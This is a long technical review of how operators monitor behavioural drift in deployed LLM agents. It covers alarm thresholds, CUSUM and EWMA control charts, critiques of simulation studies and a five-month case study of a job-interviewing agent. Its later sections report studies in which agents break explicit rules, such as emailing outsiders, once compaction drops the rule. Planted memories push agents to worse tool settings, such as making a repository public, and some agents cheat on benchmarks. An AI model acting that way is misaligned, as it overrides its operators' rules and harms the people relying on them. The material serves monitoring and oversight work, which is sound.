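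**Minimum session counts.** Small windows need special treatment because they can cause false alarms, as Singh's experiment shows. It simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift, using a public dataset about adult incomes. One detector was the population stability index, a common industry measure that sorts values into ten bins and compares their shares with those in a reference. Its usual limit of 0.2 is not adjusted for sample size. With 50 records a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none.

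Detecting a shift of d standard deviations in a median, with a threshold of three standard errors, requires at least (3 × 1.25/d)² sessions, which is 57 when d is 0.5. An agent with nine sessions a day takes about a week to collect that many, so its 24-hour comparison should stay off. Changes that last only a day or two will then probably go unnoticed.

### Tuning the limits step by step

1. Replay quiet history. Run the monitor over perhaps 90 past days without known changes, giving it only the data that existed on each day. Every alert counts as a false alarm. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, likewise recommends starting with a quiet period and choosing settings that give the desired false-alarm rate. If no alert appears in 90 days, the true rate could still be as high as one a month.
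2. Resample at production sample sizes. If the monitor will compare 400 sessions with a baseline of 12,000, draw samples of those sizes from the quiet data, record the gap, and repeat a thousand times or more. The spread of these gaps shows how much noise to expect.
3. Inject known shifts. Add 10% to every cost from a chosen date, let another measurement rise gradually over two months, and delete the policy search from a fifth of refund trajectories. Repeat this with different starting dates.
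4. Measure delay and false alarms for a range of limits. Include the shifts that the monitor never detected, since an average of the successful cases alone would look too good.
5. Choose the limit by the cost of each error, then check it on a quiet month that played no part in the choice.
6. Review the limit with labelled alerts. After each investigation, someone records whether behaviour had really changed, what caused the change and whether it did harm. *Nautilus Compass* asks users to label borderline alerts first, which should reduce the work about tenfold according to a theoretical estimate that still needs a test with real users.

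The sample sizes in step 2 matter because both samples in a comparison add noise. Narayanan and Nagaraj compare a reference of 500 trajectories with a window of 100, so the variance of the gap is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100. Splitting the reference into two halves of 250 reduces this to 1/250 + 1/250, which is a third lower. In their simulation, a limit set from such a split flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest risk tier.

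Drawing sessions independently mixes sessions from different days and removes the real differences between days. In the cost example, the resampled medians would have a standard deviation of 0.279 cents instead of 0.445. A limit of three standard deviations would then be 0.84 cents, and 6% of ordinary days would exceed it instead of 0.27%. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that independent resampling can be too optimistic when nearby values resemble each other, and suggest resampling blocks of time. An operator could draw whole days or, to preserve the weekly cycle, whole weeks.

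Tuning sometimes shows that no limit works. In a cohort separate from the 48 runs, *KAISEN* found that the monitor missed the same two runs at all three limits tried, which suggests that the data were too noisy for any setting. The paper recommends no default limit and advises users to fix an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrate on data from their own patients. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) applied drift detectors to single conversations of 100 turns. For each detector, he chose the most sensitive limit that kept false alarms on unchanged conversations within a set rate. At these limits, the detectors could find only very large drops in quality within a single conversation. An operator who gets a result like this can collect more sessions or accept a longer delay, but lowering the limit would only bring back the false alarms.

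You can make the choice in step 5 with a short calculation. Suppose one agent has 20 measurements, each checked once a day. A false alarm costs $100 of someone's time. Four times a year, a measurement shifts by 3 standard deviations of its daily median, and each day between the shift and the alert costs $300.

| Limit | False alarms a year | Days to detect | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
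|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 91 | 1.4 | $9,100 | $1,700 | $10,800 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0 | $2,000 | $2,400 | $4,400 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | $300 | $3,900 | $4,200 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.3 | $50 | $7,600 | $7,600 |

Limits of 3 and 3.5 cost almost the same, so the choice between them matters little. But if each day of undetected drift cost $2,000, a limit of 3 would cost about $18,000 a year and a limit of 3.5 about $26,000. The estimates of cost and frequency will be rough, but making them at least requires the operator to say how bad a missed change would be. SAS lists this economic approach as one of three ways to design a control chart, along with choosing the average time between alerts and choosing the error probabilities.

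### Control charts

Quality engineers have long used control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alert when it crosses a limit. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, checks each value separately, usually against limits three standard deviations from the mean. Comparing each day's median with a fixed level also treats each day separately. Two other charts, CUSUM and EWMA, combine each value with earlier ones, which makes them better at detecting small lasting shifts.

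CUSUM is short for "cumulative sum". It adds up small deviations until together they are too large to be chance. Let y be today's deviation from the reference, in standard deviations of the daily median. The chart for upward shifts calculates

C today = max(0, C yesterday + y − k)

and raises an alert when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum does the same for downward shifts. The allowance k is subtracted each day so that ordinary noise does not accumulate. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect. A smaller k works better for small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones.

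With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 a day to the CUSUM, so the alert comes after ten or eleven days. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with fifteen simulated values. The process has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 for the first seven values, and the mean then rises to 56.5. None of the values crosses the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65, but the CUSUM exceeds 5 at the twelfth value, five values after the change. The CUSUM is less accurate at dating the change, because it was last at zero at the first value, which would suggest that the shift began six values earlier than it did.

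EWMA stands for "exponentially weighted moving average". Each day it mixes the new value with the previous average:

z today = λ × x today + (1 − λ) × z yesterday

With λ = 0.2, today's value has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, and the day before's 12.8%. Once the chart has run for a while, its limits are L × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ)) on either side of the reference, where σ is the standard deviation of the daily medians and L sets the width. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, the chart behaves like a Shewhart chart when λ is near 1 and like a CUSUM when λ is near 0. The notes also warn against adding persistence rules to an EWMA, because successive averages share most of their data.

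The next table gives the average number of days until an alert. The figures come from the textbook chapter, except those for the persistence rule. Shifts are in standard deviations of the daily median, and the figures assume normal noise, independent days and a known standard deviation.

| Method | No change | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day beyond 3 | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
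| Two days in a row beyond 1.8 | 401 | 116 | 27 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | 465 | 40 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA detect a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a single-day limit, and they raise fewer false alarms. Their advantage disappears at a shift of three standard deviations, which is why many factories run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together. An agent's operator can likewise use a 24-hour comparison to catch large shifts and a CUSUM to catch small ones.

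The gain over a 7-day window is smaller. An EWMA with λ = 0.25 has the same noise as a plain average of the last seven days, since 0.25/(2 − 0.25) = 1/7, and differs mainly in giving the latest days more weight. The charts are most useful when a small shift would be serious and data arrive slowly. *Control charts*, a summary of the EWMA standard from Senegal's standards body (ASN), lists slow production, expensive testing and safety risks among the reasons to use an EWMA chart. Weekly quality marks from human reviewers fit that description well.

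Both charts need a fixed reference. A CUSUM takes 38 days on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and by then a 30-day rolling baseline would have completely absorbed the shift. With a fixed reference, both charts also suit gradual drift. JMP's software manual *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends CUSUM for gradual drift without a sudden shift.

The charts in the textbook work with raw values and means, so extreme sessions could distort them. Using daily medians avoids most of that problem, but one extraordinary day can still trigger a CUSUM. If the order database fails and the day's score is 8, the sum rises by 7.5 and passes the limit at once. Capping each day's score at 3 means an alert takes at least three bad days when the sum starts at zero. The cap also delays alerts about large real changes, which the 24-hour comparison would have to detect.

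An operator can also use a CUSUM to check whether a repair has worked. Restarting the sum at h/2 instead of zero makes the chart more sensitive at first. If a shift of one standard deviation is still present, the average detection delay falls from 10.4 to 6.4 days. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 days.

Shukla uses an EWMA as the baseline and flags a score that departs from it, so the monitor does not work as a control chart. With the default λ of 0.25, the gap between the score and the baseline after a lasting step is 75% of the step at the first observation, 24% at the fifth and 6% at the tenth. This can work well for brief disturbances such as a spike in tool use, but a lasting change has to trigger the alert within the first few observations, before the baseline catches up.

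### After an alert

An investigator should first check the data, because this takes minutes and can explain the whole gap. The session count may have dropped sharply, a tool may have stopped writing to the log, or the vendor may have raised its prices, making every session more expensive without any change in behaviour. The investigator should then check whether other agents' metrics shifted on the same day. If forty of them did, a shared model or database is a more likely cause than forty separate faults.

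If the data are sound, the investigator breaks the gap down by task type and checks when it began against the change log, allowing for the lag in the window median.

When the log does not explain the change, Richard and colleagues describe three ways to look for the cause:

- Tracing compares trajectories from before and after the change to find the tools, plans and stored notes that were involved. It doesn't prove which of them caused the difference.
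- Replay runs an old session again with the recorded tool results in place of live ones. The investigator can then vary one thing at a time, such as the prompt. The results apply only to the interactions that the company recorded.
- Varying the memory means running the agent with its accumulated notes, with altered notes and with none, while everything else stays the same. If the old behaviour returns when the notes are gone, they are probably the cause. Tracing the problem to a particular note requires a record of where each note came from, which companies rarely keep.

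When an investigation finds nothing, the easiest response is to raise the limit. Each increase reduces false alarms and may look reasonable. But if the limit gradually rises from 3 to 5 over a year, the average time to detect a shift of 3 standard deviations grows from 2 days to 44. This delay goes unnoticed because labelled alerts include no examples of the changes the monitor missed.

Automatic adjustment can have the same effect. *Nautilus Compass* compares users' prompts with examples of unwanted patterns. It multiplies an example's weight by 0.7 after each false alert and by 1.1 after each correct one. An example needs nearly four correct alerts to make up for one false alert, so about 79% of its alerts must be correct for it to keep its weight. The system partly offsets this by turning correctly flagged prompts into new examples, and it tests the adjusted set against the old one.

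*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM whose limit adjusts itself to hold false alarms at a chosen rate. The formula as printed raises the limit after every step without an alert and lowers it slightly after an alert, so the limit would keep climbing until alerts practically stopped. The paper's proof suggests that a sign in the formula is reversed. With the sign corrected, the limit would still rise during a lasting change, because the rule treats correct and false alerts alike.

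A company can guard against this by deciding in advance which changes the monitor must detect and how quickly, for example a 15% rise in cost within five days. Before anyone raises a limit, the monitor has to pass the injection test again with the new value. If it fails, the company has to reduce false alarms another way, such as by splitting the measurement by type of task or collecting more sessions.

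## Experiments with simulated and induced drift

Some researchers study drift by writing a program that generates an agent's logs and adds drift partway through. Others run real language models, change something such as the agent's memory, and measure how the behaviour responds. Simulated logs are easy to produce and the experimenter knows exactly when the drift began, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions built into the program.

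### A simulation that assumes drift

Rath simulated 847 workflows in which several agents share the work: 412 in office automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. The median workflow had 127 interactions and the longest had 1,847. To measure drift, Rath combined twelve measures into the Agent Stability Index, which is 1 for perfectly stable behaviour:

| Group | Weight | The three measures in it |
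|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Meaning of the outputs, steps of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice, order and parameters of tools |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handover, specialisation |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in reply length, new kinds of error, human interventions |

The index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions and raises an alert when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. No single measure affects the index much. If an agent began to use its tools in a completely different order, the measure of tool order could fall from 1 to 0, but the index would fall by only 0.083 (a third of 0.25). An agent that started at 0.94, as the simulated ones typically did, would still be at about 0.86.

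Drift began after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure uses a looser threshold of 0.85 rather than the alert's 0.75. Rath reports that the index initially fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions. At that rate, it would take about 120 interactions to fall from 0.94 to 0.75. Half the workflows had ended by interaction 127, so many would have finished at about the time the alert could first appear.

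Rath's success rates of 87.3% and 50.6% compare stable systems, whose index was above 0.85, with drifted systems, whose index was below 0.70. They don't describe the same systems before and after drift. Some of the other differences between the two groups are partly circular. For example, the drifted group had 0.98 human interventions per task and the stable group had 0.31, but the intervention rate is one of the twelve measures used to assign systems to the groups.

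None of this shows how common drift is. In the simulation, nearly half the agents had drifted from their original task by 600 interactions. A simple simulator can produce the same result if each agent has a 0.1% chance of starting to drift at every interaction, since 45% will then have drifted after 600 interactions. With a 0.01% chance, only 6% will. The programmer chooses this probability rather than measuring it in real agents. Rath's limitations section describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, but the methods and results describe simulations throughout, so the figures are best read as projections.

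A simulation of this kind could still test how soon a monitor detects the drift that the programmer put in, but Rath reports neither a detection delay nor a false-alarm rate for the 0.75 alert.

### Speed and false alarms in simulated logs

Shukla does report both, for a method called Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring. It works in three steps:

1. Turn each measurement into a z-score by subtracting its rolling mean and dividing by its rolling standard deviation. The default window is 80 observations.
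2. Combine the z-scores into five scores, for efficiency, robustness, safety, users' experience and cost. Flag any score that moves too far from its own EWMA, the weighted average that favours recent values.
3. Check all five scores together with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of values is.

The distance is D² = (S − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (S − μ), where S holds the current scores, μ holds their averages, and Σ describes how much they vary and how closely they move together. Suppose cost and duration have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. D² is 4.4 if both are 2 standard deviations above average, but 40 if cost is 2 above and duration is 2 below. With two scores, D² exceeds 9.2 by chance only 1% of the time, so the check would flag the second combination but not the first, even though neither score is remarkable by itself.

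Shukla simulated logs of software, data-quality and credit-risk work and injected four kinds of anomaly. For goal drift, in which agents depart from their specification, the averages over ten runs were:

| Method | Time to detect | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| EWMA only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Both together | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

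The combined method was both faster and less prone to false positives, so its speed here doesn't come from a looser limit. But it is unclear how much time the method saves. The figures for goal drift imply a saving of 6.7 seconds over fixed limits, while the text gives savings of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all anomaly types. The false-positive rate also varies with the setting. When Shukla set the method to catch 95% of all anomalies, the rate was 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed limits.

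Detection within seconds suits a workflow that goes wrong while it is running. For gradual change, which is closer to behavioural drift, Shukla reports that the method caught 90% of cases with a false-positive rate of 10%. If that rate applied to every check, the company with 200 agents in the earlier example would get 1,200 false alarms a day from its 12,000 daily checks.

Shukla also collected 8,400 events from an assistant that office workers used over two weeks. Two people independently marked the anomalies and largely agreed. These events could have been the most valuable part of the study, but Shukla gives no separate results for them. Two weeks is also too short to fill a 30-day window.

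The study also does not compare means with medians. The rolling mean and standard deviation are vulnerable to masking, and one of the injected anomalies was a sudden rise in tool use, so a version with medians and MADs would have been a natural addition.

### How a mismatch in sample sizes causes false alarms

Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents to test a monitor that tracks an agent's written reasoning. The monitor turns each piece of reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages the embeddings of 500 approved sessions for a top-tier agent and, separately, those of the latest 100 sessions. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The simulation used random vectors of 128 numbers as embeddings, so it involved no language model.

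Setting the alert limit from two halves of the approved sessions understates the variance by only a third, which seems too little to flag about 90% of sound top-tier agents wrongly. The number of dimensions explains it, if the chance variation is about equal in all of them:

1. The score adds up chance variation in about 127 directions. High and low values largely cancel out, so the total has a standard deviation of only about 12.5% of its average.
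2. With halves, the average score is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. A limit that 5% of scores exceed is then about 21% higher, at 0.0097.
3. In service, the average score is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. The typical sound agent is therefore 24% above the limit.
4. Scores vary by only 12.5%, so over 90% of sound agents exceed it.

Resampling the approved sessions at the live sample sizes removes the mismatch. With the limit set this way, all ten sound agents scored about 0.6 to 0.9 times the limit.

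A window median is a single number, so at the same sample sizes the same mistake would do less harm, raising the rate of false flags from 5% to about 11%. But the samples are far more unequal in a comparison of 24 hours with 30 days. If a shop with 400 sessions a day split its 12,000 baseline sessions in half to set a limit meant to flag 5% of ordinary days, the limit would flag about 48% of them, even if there were no real differences between days.

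The simulation provides little evidence about how well the method detects small changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj injected a drift of 0.60 at right angles to the agent's original direction, which turns the average by about 31 degrees if that direction has a length of 1. The seven drifted agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit, and no agent scored just above it. A drift a third as large would add only about 0.02 to the score, which is roughly the limit for top-tier agents.

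The perfect separation of sound and drifted agents also comes from a single run. At the false-alarm rates Narayanan and Nagaraj allowed for each tier, ten sound agents would all pass in about 55% of runs. One run without false alarms is therefore weak evidence that those rates are right.

### Comparing prompts instead of behaviour

*Nautilus Compass* uses real text, but it examines the user's prompts before the agent acts. It compares each prompt with 25 sentences describing good working habits and 35 describing known mistakes, such as putting a secret key directly into a file. The drift score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest good-habit sentences minus its average similarity to the three closest mistake sentences.

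The main test used 100 prompts, half of them good and half bad. The paper measures accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad prompt is scored as worse than a randomly chosen good one. The first version scored 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5, because its sentences were abstract maxims. Rewriting them as concrete actions raised the AUC to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84.

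The final figure of 0.92 came after the developer added ten sentences modelled on test prompts that the system had misclassified. The paper acknowledges that this contaminates the test. Its abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real coding sessions, but the evaluation section describes those results as still to come. Until they appear, there is little evidence that the system works on new prompts.

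Even a perfect score would not show that the system detects behavioural drift. The support agent that stopped searching the policy before half its refunds would have received the same customer messages as before, so the score would not have changed. The system also judges each prompt separately, so it uses no time windows.

In a second experiment, six models answered 20 risky prompts with and without a drift warning, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. With the warning, the average score rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a difference well within what chance could produce. Resistance to invented agreements improved from 0.800 to 0.871, with a p-value of about 0.03. But this was one of four qualities tested, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to about 0.12.

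### Preferences that leak from memory

In Rath's simulation, agents with long-term memory stayed more stable, and regular summaries of their history halved the drift. Experiments on running models show that memory and summaries can also cause drift. An article in Mint reported two such experiments, one on stored preferences and one on forgotten rules.

In the first study, *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories about a user's private life and then a professional task to which those memories were irrelevant. For example, an agent that remembered that the user skims novels might choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

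The experiment covered 105 scenarios and eight models. Each scenario listed the settings that mattered and which values would be worse. The models moved 38% to 83% of these settings to a worse value when given memories that expressed a preference, compared with 5% to 12% when given neutral memories of similar length. The neutral memories are a good control because they show that the content of the memories caused the change, not just the extra text.

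The scenarios are worst cases, however, because a language model wrote each one and revised it over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Many memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories from other scenarios to remove the shared words, the effect fell to 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and to only 41% in GPT-5.4.

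To see whether real tools are vulnerable, researchers used a language model to scan 6,062 tools on 288 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The model flagged 608 tools, or 10%. One flagged setting decides whether a code repository is private or public.

A flag was only a prediction, so Dabas and colleagues tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools with GPT-5.2. They induced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. At those rates, about 510 of all the flagged tools and 330 of all the unflagged ones would be vulnerable. The true share of vulnerable tools may therefore be nearer 14% than 10%, although the estimate for unflagged tools is very rough because it rests on three cases in 50. Both percentages include any tool that could be affected by memories designed to cause drift. How often ordinary memories cause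 drift is unknown.

This change is hard for a monitor to detect because the agent still calls the right tool at the right time. The number of calls, the tool mix and the order of steps stay the same, and only an argument changes. An operator would have to log important arguments and track them as rates, such as the share of new repositories that are public. If each user has a separate memory, the change may also affect only one user's sessions and barely change the overall rate.

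### Rules lost in summaries

The second experiment is about compacting an agent's history. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule early in a session, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a series of harmless tasks, the user asked for something that would break the rule. A program checked whether the agent's final tool call broke it, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

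Seven models never broke a rule when they could see the full history. After compaction, they broke rules in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received a rule acted against it in 47% of episodes, because most of the requests were ordinary ones that a helpful assistant would carry out.

The often-quoted total of 1,323 episodes covers seven experimental conditions, including deliberate attacks and a defence. The comparison between 0% and 30% is based on 189 episodes on each side, and each model's figure is based on only 27. A larger run on five of the models found a rise of 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 43.

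Chen also showed that the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule when its long history was not compacted, broke it in 60% of episodes when a summary left the rule out, and obeyed it again when the same summary included the rule. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. In tests of company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke 7% of them with its own summaries and 53% with summaries by DeepSeek. A company could therefore change its agent's behaviour just by switching to a cheaper model for summaries.

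The test was harsh because Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries and every session ended with a request for something prohibited. When the limit went from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%. Rules in a protected system prompt survived compaction completely.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied longer and more realistic work, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation, and also found that summaries lose rules. The first summary left out about one of three rules against cheating, and by the tenth about two were missing. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 36% of instructions about how to work but only 6% of those about what to build.

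Losing a rule did not explain when the agents broke one. In the runs Salle and colleagues examined, cheating began before the first compaction. For two of the models, the scores also hardly changed when compaction happened more often. Chen's 30% is therefore best read as the risk of a violation when someone asks for a prohibited action soon after the rule has disappeared, rather than as the rate at which agents break rules in normal work.

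Compaction can also make agents less successful. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) used only tasks that an agent had completed without compaction. After compaction, the average success rate was 56.7%, and 68.5% with the best summarising method. If a single success was enough to include a task, part of this fall is due to chance, because the agent would have failed some of those tasks on a second attempt even without compaction.

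In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, compaction multiplied the number of calls per run by 1.7 to 3.1. Turning compaction on for every session could therefore cause a clear jump in the median number of calls, which may be the first change an operator notices. Compaction barely changed how the strongest agents worked, but in one weaker group the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

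The rate of rule violations needs to be tracked separately. Suppose compaction occurs in 5% of the support agent's sessions and the agent then breaks a rule in 10% of those, or 0.5% of all sessions. If conversations grow longer and compaction reaches 20% of sessions, the violation rate quadruples to 2%, which is still far too low to move a median.

### What a fair test would need

None of these experiments compares medians and MADs across 24-hour, 7-day and 30-day windows, and no published test on agents appears to do so. A fair test would run an agent with its model, prompt, tools, stored notes and mix of tasks held constant. It would last at least 60 days, since the longest window takes 30 days to fill and a change takes another 30 to pass through it.

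The experimenters would then make one known change at a time. They could switch the model that writes summaries, add a preference to the agent's memory, or remove an instruction from the prompt. Some changes should be sudden and others gradual, and some should be barely large enough to matter. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) is a partial precedent. It applies CUSUM alarms to agents with four kinds of injected failure, which it describes as a deliberately narrow selection, but the alarms monitor behaviour within a run rather than across weeks.

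An identical agent should run alongside, unchanged, to measure ordinary variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues that without measuring this variation first, nobody can tell a real effect from noise. *The Moving Target* (2026) found that benchmark scores changed by an average of 8.0 points between successive generations of open chat models, compared with about 2.2 points expected from noise alone.

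To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises no more than one false alarm a year, experimenters would need to run unchanged agents for about 1,100 agent-days without a false alarm. Twelve independent agents could do that in three months.

All methods should be tested on the same logs. The most important comparison is with the same windows using means and standard deviations, because only that comparison shows whether the robust statistics help. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names two other methods that are standard in industry, the population stability index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A CUSUM of daily medians against a fixed reference should also be included. Each method's alarm threshold should be set on separate data to give the same false-alarm rate, so that differences in detection speed don't come from some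 thresholds being looser than others.

The experiments should vary the share of extreme sessions, perhaps from 0% to 10%. With no extreme sessions, the mean will probably detect small changes sooner than the median. As the share grows, the median will probably start to detect them sooner, and the experiments would measure the share at which this happens. In some runs, the drift should itself be an increase in extreme sessions, as when an agent starts getting stuck in loops, because the median is expected to detect this poorly. Other runs should change only the task mix, so that every alert about behaviour is a false alarm.

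Finally, experiments have to account for how rare drift is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out that precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common the problem is in the test data. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the windows that contain drift and 1% of those that don't. If half the test windows contain drift, 99% of its alerts will be correct, but if only one in 200 does, that share falls to 31%.

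## What has been observed in deployed agents

When an agent is in live service, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows when drift began, and the customers, the software and the people who grade the agent's work may change at the same time as the agent. In a preliminary working paper from October 2026, Zhang and Esposito follow one agent under these conditions, in enough detail to show how hard it is to tell these changes apart.

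### One interviewing agent over five months

The agent, Zara, interviews job applicants by video for micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. One model handles the live conversation, and another does the reasoning and calls the tools. The firm's records imply between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week. From late March to late August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recordings, well under 1% of the total, in 14 batches about two weeks apart.

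The reviewers scored nine aspects of each interview, including conversation structure, latency (how long the agent takes to reply) and whether audio and video stayed in sync. The average of the nine scores is a stability index, which Zhang and Esposito express in standard deviations. Reviewers also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session.

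The typical aspect got full marks in over 90% of recordings, so the median and MAD would be of little use here. Zhang and Esposito instead use means and the share of interviews that lost a mark.

### When the reviewers change

Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch, with marks that averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's for the same batches. (A third reviewer scored only 47 recordings.)

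This difference hid nearly all of the agent's improvement. On 10 August, B scored 112 of the batch's 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. The agent's adjusted score had risen by 0.48 since 9 May, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw scores rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month and the adjusted scores by 0.102.

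A median of the raw marks would not have solved the problem, because B's marks made up nearly half the data and were mostly wrong in the same direction.

Adding a constant to all of B's marks would not have solved the problem either. B marked latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and the two agreed on whether the video had frozen. They differed most where the form required a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B was more lenient than A on critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches. A firm that corrected every mark by the same amount might try to fix the wrong part of its agent.

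Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers, keeping at least one reviewer in all batches, and estimating the differences between reviewers within batches before reporting any trend. They also count a new version of a model judge as a new reviewer. Overlapping reviews cannot reveal a change that all the reviewers share. If reviewers A and B had both become more lenient over the summer, the agent would have seemed to improve, and only re-marking old recordings could have revealed the mistake.

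### Movement that the change log did not explain

The adjusted figures come from a model with two stages. The first treats each mark as a sum:

mark = agent's state in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise

Because A and B scored the same batches, the model can estimate their difference in severity and remove it. The second stage treats the 14 batch values as noisy readings of a state that changes by a small random amount each week, and q is the variance of that change. The agent's estimated path is flat when q is zero and follows the batch values more closely as q grows. Zhang and Esposito choose the q that makes the observed values most likely. The resulting path rises from 0.05 to 0.58 between 29 March and 10 August, an improvement of 0.53 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.07.

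To find out how much of the movement the firm's records explained, they let the state jump freely across the three dates on which new software reached production. Those jumps then no longer count towards q:

| Movement counted | Standard deviation of one week's movement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 |
| All except at the three deployments | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 |
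| Also leaving out late May | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.151 |

Leaving out the deployments hardly changes the estimate, so most of the movement happened at other times. The largest shift, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the previous deployment. Leaving out late May as well reduces the estimate to zero, but the upper end of its interval is 0.151, so the data do not rule out some steady movement in the other weeks.

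B joined on 21 May, close to the time of the shift, so the difference between A's and B's marking may explain some of it. In the batches on either side of the shift, B's marks were 0.66 and 0.53 below A's, but the model corrects both by about 0.79. By a rough calculation, this overcorrection accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.34. It probably doesn't account for the rest, because A and B marked conversation structure almost alike, and the share of interviews that lost a mark for it still fell from 63% to 23% over the five months, mostly between 9 May and 1 June.

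Zhang and Esposito name three possible sources of the unlogged movement:

- A change may have reached production without an entry in the code repository, for example in the configuration or in prompts stored elsewhere. The firm's engineers could check this.
- The vendor may have updated a model behind its fixed name.
- The candidates may have changed. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who came by referral fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's.

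The third explanation doesn't fit the date well, since the first of those shifts was largely over by early May and the second began in June. But the recordings carry no information about the job or the candidate, so nobody can compare recordings with similar jobs and candidates. The April deployment may also have taken several batches to show its full effect. The paper therefore describes movement that the change log does not account for, and does not call all of it drift in the agent.

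The rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Around the April deployment, the index improved by 0.20 standard deviations while critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points, so the release may have improved routine behaviour while making serious faults more common. Recording problems may also have contributed to the measured rise. When a candidate reconnected during an interview, a second recording could overwrite the first, and a reviewer might have blamed the agent for the damage.

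### How often to re-evaluate

A firm that evaluates rarely saves money but knows less about its agent. Zhang and Esposito write the average weekly cost as

c/h + κ(P₀ + qh/2)

where c is the cost of a batch, h is the number of weeks between batches, P₀ is the variance of the firm's estimate just after a batch, and κ turns uncertainty into money. If the batches are large enough to make sampling noise small, the cheapest interval is about

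h = √(2c / (κq))

The paper does not calculate this interval for micro1, because neither the cost of a batch nor κ was observable. The example here uses an invented κ. Reviewers' pay was $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. If misjudging the agent by 0.2 standard deviations costs $1,000 a week, κ is 1,000/0.2² = 25,000. With q at 0.086², or 0.0074, the best interval is √(7,200/185), about six weeks. The ends of the 95% interval for q give about 3 and 13 weeks. Because the formula takes a square root, quadrupling the cost of an error only halves the interval.

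A second formula needs no costs. It gives the time until the firm's uncertainty is as large as a change it cares about, D:

weeks = (D² − P) / q

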